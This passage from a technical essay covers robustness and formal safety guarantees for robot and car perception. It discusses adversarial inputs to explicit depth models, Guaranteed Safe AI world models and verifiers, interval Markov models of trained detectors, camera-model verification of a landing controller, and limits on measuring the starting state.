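The attacker might instead be able to change only a few readings, but by a lot. If the handle is 1 metre away and false readings can go up to 7 metres, 26 false readings are enough under the plain Gaussian score. With an outlier term, the attacker must make more than half of the handle's pixels look like wall, which is much closer to what the hypothesis about generation predicts. As with the digits, protection depends on matching the score to the kind of change the attacker can make.

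But the attacker could also turn the mug so that its body hides the handle. The recording is then genuine, and the program reports a cup with 60% probability, as in the earlier example.

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, search for deceptive inputs of this kind automatically. They treat Bayesian models of human vision as an attacker would treat a classifier. Their programming language can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the model's inference, so an optimiser can follow the gradient towards an illusion. They produced illusions involving colour, size and faces.

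Colour shows why such inputs exist. The light reaching a camera from a matte surface is roughly the surface's reflectance multiplied by the strength of the illumination. A grey card that reflects 40% of the light falling on it therefore sends back as much as a white card that reflects 80% of a light half as strong. If the surroundings suggest that the light is dim, a Bayesian observer should conclude that the card is white. Someone who places a grey card in misleading surroundings can therefore fool an observer whose prior, likelihood and calculations are all reasonable.

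These illusions are adversarial examples for explicit models, and a better search wouldn't remove them. They differ from the tiny changes that fool ordinary networks because they exploit assumptions that somebody wrote down. An engineer who knows that the program was written for ordinary surroundings can add a light meter or a second camera. With a learned generator, the engineer would first have to discover which assumptions were built into the network during training.

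An attacker can also target the search instead of the score. For instance, Ost and colleagues' car tracker never renders a car that its detector misses. Searching with random moves or a coarse grid over the whole scene makes such an attack harder but requires more renderings.

Explicit depth scorers need to be tested directly against attacks, and Bayes3D's noise tests are no substitute. Results from an easier test can be misleading. In Fetaya and colleagues' tests on photographs, the same model stopped one attack at least 94% of the time but never stopped another.

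## What does a safety guarantee need from perception, and which approach supplies it?

A system that has survived every attack so far may still fail the next one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance when an AI system's failures would be serious. They propose a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies auditable evidence that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. This evidence could be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

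Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the specification is that the car must not hit it. In the world model, the brakes start to work 0.2 seconds after the camera takes a picture, and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is

10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 12 metres

A verifier can prove that a car will stop in time if it brakes now and the obstacle is more than 12 metres away. If the perception system reports 14 metres but the obstacle is really 10 metres away, the car will hit it at about 4.5 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because it covers only obstacles more than 12 metres away.

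A guarantee therefore needs evidence from perception that the proof covers the present situation. Like the delivery robot's distance rule, the proof's condition has to hold in every scene that fits the image, not just the best-fitting one. Perception doesn't have to describe the scene exactly, since the proof holds at both 13 metres and 30.

### What the proposal asks of perception

Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a "promising formalism" for world models and cite 3DP3 as one of several examples. They also cite later work by Gothoskar and colleagues as an example of gradually refining a rough 3D model. These citations support describing a scene as a probabilistic program, but they don't show that 3DP3 is accurate enough for a safety guarantee, which it wasn't designed to provide.

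Designers' assumptions may hold only some of the time, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of the world model to be "auditable or monitorable at run time". For self-driving cars, they propose monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over and brings the car to a safe state, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. An explicit scene suits such monitoring, since a second program can inspect the residual while the car is moving.

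"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A classifier that outputs only labels belongs at level 0, because its assumptions about the world are implicit in its training. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a trained system generates causal models that people can test, and at level 3, human experts have audited the whole causal model. Experts could plausibly do this for a depth renderer and a simple prior over objects on a table. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. For a depth camera, this would mean deriving its stray reflections and edge errors from physics instead of measuring them.

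Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might want this level for sensors, but a camera can't meet it for any useful claim about distance, because no such claim is true in every world that fits a picture. In the delivery robot example, a person and a half-size figure at half the distance produce the same picture.

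Their advice to specify safety for the whole system is more helpful. Nobody has formally defined what makes a set of pixels a pedestrian, but an engineer can define a collision using positions and distances. Perception then has to estimate the distances correctly, but it may not need to identify the object.

### From a posterior to a bound on collisions

An explicit scene model can give the car a posterior over the obstacle's distance. Suppose 99.8% of the probability goes to scenes with an obstacle about 14 metres away, spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The other 0.2% goes to a smaller object 10 metres away that would look the same. Twelve metres is four standard deviations below 14, so

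P(distance < 12 m | image) = 0.998 × 0.00003 + 0.002 × 1 ≈ 0.2%

Almost all of this risk comes from the second possibility. A program that reported only the best scene and its margin of error would estimate the risk at 0.003%.

The same posterior can be used to decide whether the car can wait for another picture. If the next one arrives in 0.1 seconds, the car will have travelled another metre, so the obstacle must be at least 13 metres away now for waiting to be safe. The probability that it is closer than that is about 2.5%. If the specification allows a risk of at most 1%, the car has to brake immediately.

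To get from the posterior to a bound on real collisions, the engineer has to add two terms:

P(collision | image) ≤ P(distance < 12 m | image) + η + δ

Here η is the largest possible error in the program's calculated probability, and δ is the probability that at least one of the model's assumptions is false. If η is 0.1% and δ is 1%, the bound is 1.3%, and most of it comes from δ. The assumptions behind δ and η are easy to list but hard to quantify.

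| Assumption | An example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The prior is right about how common each scene is | The car is passing a shop that displays half-size figures |
| The program can describe every obstacle | Somebody has stretched a cable across the road |
| The renderer has the right shapes and camera position | A knock has turned the camera slightly |
| The noise model is right, including its independence assumptions | Glare affects hundreds of pixels at once |
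| The program has found and weighted all the relevant scenes | The search never tried the object at 10 metres |
| The car's speed and the 0.2-second delay are right | The computer takes half a second to process the picture |
| The brakes perform as expected | The road is wet |
| The obstacle stays still | The obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the car |
| The software and hardware match the ones in the proof | A late software update changed the braking controller |

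Small errors in these assumptions can greatly increase the risk. If the standard deviation should have been 1 metre instead of 0.5, the risk rises from 0.2% to 2.5%. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 14.5 metres and the risk to 84%, even though the perception system has made no error.

Replacing the posterior with a pose certificate or a conformal set would remove some of these assumptions and add others, but the assumptions about the brakes and the obstacle's movement would remain.

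A journey also involves many decisions, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the combined risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten pictures a second and an ε of 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 55% after one minute. To guarantee 99.9% for an hour, ε has to be below about one in 36 million. The real risk may be much lower, because many errors do no harm and the next picture often corrects them, but proving this requires a model of how errors follow one another.

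### Bounding the errors of a trained detector

The rival approach keeps the trained network, measures how often it fails, and calculates how those failures affect the whole system. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this for an automatic braking system whose detector reports whether each image contains an obstacle. Their method doesn't depend on how the detector works internally, so it can be used with any network.

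They model the detector as an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from one to another after each action. In the interval version, each probability can be anywhere in a stated range. The ranges come from three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, such as 20 to 25 metres.
2. Count how often the detector saw the obstacle in each bin, and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate. They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which never covers the true rate less often than it is supposed to.
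3. Widen each interval, because the detection rate can differ between the near and far ends of a bin. They estimate this difference by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

Suppose there are ten bins and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all of them together. Each bin then needs an interval with 99.5% confidence, so that the ten chances of error add up to at most 5%. If the detector found the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 pictures in one bin, that bin's interval is roughly 87% to 93%. If the fitted curve changes by 5 percentage points across the bin, the interval widens by that much on each side, to roughly 82% to 98%.

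Narrower bins need less widening in the third step, but they contain fewer pictures, so their confidence intervals are wider.

Cleaveland and colleagues combine these ranges with a cautious model of the car and its controller. A program called PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision. They prove that the true probability lies between these limits with the chosen confidence, provided that the third step widens each interval enough. The fitted curve only estimates the widening needed. They report that this assumption largely held in their experiments, and leave the theory for future work.

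They first tested the method on an artificial detector whose true detection rate they knew. Its chance of detecting the obstacle fell with distance and was 50% at 35 metres. The limits contained the observed safety rate for every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, the limits did so only for very narrow bins. With wide bins, however, the limits were far apart, which makes them less useful.

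The second test used YOLO11, a trained object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The detector's measured detection rates came from 500 drives towards a red Toyota Prius at 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 data points. In 500 further runs with the braking system, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed 330 times. This puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The full method's limits on the crash rate contained this whole range for every bin width. An earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, gave limits that never contained the true rate.

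The limits were correct, but the braking system they described crashed in two runs out of three. An engineer can use a valid bound to find out that a system is unsafe, but fixing the system takes separate work.

The method also assumes that the 181,000 data points are independent when it computes the Clopper-Pearson interval. They came from only 500 approaches, about 360 from each, and successive pictures from one approach are very similar, so the interval may be too narrow. The model of the whole system also assumes that the chance of a detection depends on the car's present state and not on whether the detector has just missed the obstacle.

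This matters for braking because one missed picture is usually harmless but a long run of them isn't. A detector that misses 10% of pictures at random will miss ten in a row about once in 10 billion tries. If a second detector also misses 10%, but its misses come from patches of glare that last several seconds, the chance could be close to one in ten. Both detectors have the same average in every bin, so the method would give them the same ranges.

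### Checking a network against a model of the camera

Graphics can also help verify a trained network without replacing it. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) describes a way to check a network that lands an aircraft using camera images of the runway. The method combines "data-driven design", in which the network learns to fly from examples, with "model-based verification", in which an explicit model of the camera supplies the images for the proof.

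Software for verifying neural networks can prove, for example, that every input in one range produces an output in another. But a range of pixel values describes poorly what an aircraft's camera might see, because most combinations of pixel values don't look like a runway from any position. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore make the aircraft's position the input. They write the camera as a small neural network, with weights calculated from the camera's geometry instead of learned, and connect its output to the controller. The software can then check what the controller would do for every position in a region.

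The camera network draws the two edges of the runway in black and white. It turns a pixel on if a runway edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides, which it can work out using additions and comparisons. Perspective requires division, which this kind of network can't do exactly, so the method describes the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible positions into 4,096 regions (16 × 16 × 16) and calculated how far the controller's output could vary within a region without breaking the safety rule, which was to avoid one unsafe state during the landing. They then used a network verifier to check whether the output stayed within this limit, and they report that it did. The check took 76 seconds per region on average, so all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days.

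The images were only 16 × 16 pixels. The camera network needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, which comes to about 17,000 per edge at this size and 68 million per edge for a one-megapixel image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge this scaling problem and that their camera model has no noise. The model also omits clouds, shadows and vehicles on the runway, so the proof doesn't cover how the controller would behave if they appeared in an image.

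*Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses richer images, of scenes made of soft coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. It calculates an interval image, which gives the lowest and highest possible value of every pixel as the camera moves through a range of positions. This could help prove that no object comes into view as a camera turns through a certain angle.

An interval image always includes every possible picture, but it also includes impossible ones. If a white post might be in either of two neighbouring pixels, each pixel can be black or white, so the interval image also allows both to be white, as if there were two posts, or both to be black, as if there were none. A network might fail the check because of one of these impossible pictures, even if it would pass on both possible ones. Dividing the camera's movement into smaller steps reduces this problem but increases the computation.

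Some methods avoid modelling the camera. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) replaces the perception network with a simpler function that takes the true position and returns a set of estimates the network might give. The paper builds this function so that the whole system meets a given safety requirement, then measures how often the real network's estimates fall inside the set. For lane keeping and for a robot that follows rows of corn, they did so more than 90% of the time in some conditions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that testing such a function on samples doesn't prove that it covers everything the network might do. Their own camera model avoids this objection for images of two perfect lines, but the objection applies again to real photographs of a runway.

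These methods all start with possible scenes and compute what the camera would see, which is easier than finding the scene that explains a picture. Engineers can therefore use a renderer to check a network during design and still have the network's speed when it runs in a car or aircraft.

### Can anyone measure the starting state well enough?

Both approaches face a more general objection. A proof about the future depends on the current state of the world, which nobody can measure in enough detail for many important questions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on the state of human cells. Critics say that if engineers have to estimate the starting state, the result is also an estimate, and calling it a guarantee is misleading.

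In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes the related complaint that many papers on formal verification substantially over-claim, though he likes the method and supports it as one of several approaches to safety. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper.

A proof doesn't always need much detail. The braking proof requires only that the obstacle is more than 12 metres away, the brakes work and the road is dry. The obstacle's colour, weight and contents don't matter. Engineers can also change the system so that the proof requires less from perception. If they limit the same car to 5 metres per second, it stops in 3.5 metres, so even a poor estimate of distance may be good enough.

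Engineers can also allow for what they can't measure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could include a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier should check all of them. If the obstacle might be a pedestrian walking towards the car at up to 2 metres per second, the pedestrian could cover 4.4 metres in the 2.2 seconds before the car stops, so the proof requires 16.4 metres instead of 12. The proof no longer depends on a prediction of what the pedestrian will do, but the car has to brake earlier every time.

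Dalrymple and colleagues add that any approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reason to use world models, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the word "guarantee", because writing down that δ is at most 1% doesn't make it true.

The objection is therefore weak for a slow robot in a tidy warehouse and strong for a drug's effect on the human body. Driving is somewhere in between. A depth camera can measure the distance to a parked van well enough for a useful proof, but it can't detect a child standing behind the van. A cautious proof has to assume there might be one, so the car has to slow down whenever it passes a parked van.

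### Comparing the approaches

The approaches answer different questions, so a fair comparison has to include what each one bounds.

| | Explicit scene model | Interval model of a detector | Network checked with a camera model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | The risk in the scene in front of the car | The risk over a whole approach to an obstacle | What the controller does for every modelled image |
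| Main assumptions | The prior, renderer, noise model and search are right | The data are representative, pictures are independent and the widening is enough | Every real image is one that the camera model can produce |
| Scale so far | A few known objects, with no collision bound | One kind of obstacle in one simulator | Two runway edges in a 16 × 16 image |
| Warning outside the tested conditions | A large residual, if the change affects the image | None without a separate monitor | None without a separate monitor |

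The detector approach is closest to practical use. It works with an existing network, and Cleaveland and colleagues have compared its limits with the crash rate of a complete braking system. The explicit approach has no comparable test. But the detector's guarantee is an average over many runs, while a posterior can show that the current image is ambiguous and the car should slow down.

They also behave differently when conditions change. If Cleaveland and colleagues' data had no pictures from 80 to 85 metres, the confidence interval for that bin would run from 0 to 100%, so the verification would allow for any detection rate there. But the bins depend only on distance. If all the data came from dry days and rain lowers the detection rate in a bin from 90% to 60%, the range of 82% to 98% is wrong and nothing in the model shows it. The engineer could add rain as another variable, but would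 then need data for every combination of rain and distance, and would still have to anticipate other conditions, such as fog.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) verifies an interval model, then re-estimates the model's probabilities with data from a new environment and measures how well they agree with the original ranges. This can show that a model verified in one environment doesn't hold in another, but only after someone has collected data there.

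With an explicit scene model, rain may show up in the residual of a single image, because the renderer didn't predict the streaks. That residual can trigger the backup system before anyone has measured how rain affects accuracy. The warning works only for changes that leave a trace in the image. A wet road may look almost the same as a dry one to a depth camera, and neither approach would detect the weaker braking.

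Learned world models have a similar problem. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. Delgrange proposes that the robot keep estimating its model's reliability in each area, and that the verifier treat the shortcut as uncertified. The paper is a research proposal with no experiments, but the same rule would be sensible for an explicit model whose prior for forklifts came from the main corridor.

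Engineers could also combine the approaches. Cleaveland and colleagues' method needs only a system's outputs and the true distances, so it would also work on an explicit scene model. They could collect cases in which the program reported that the obstacle was almost certainly more than 12 metres away, and count how often it was closer. If this never happened in 3,000 independent cases, the error rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For the tested conditions, this measured rate could replace the calculated posterior and the guesses about the prior, the renderer, the noise and the search. The residual could then help detect when the car has left those conditions. The guarantee would still need separate assumptions about the brakes and the pedestrian.
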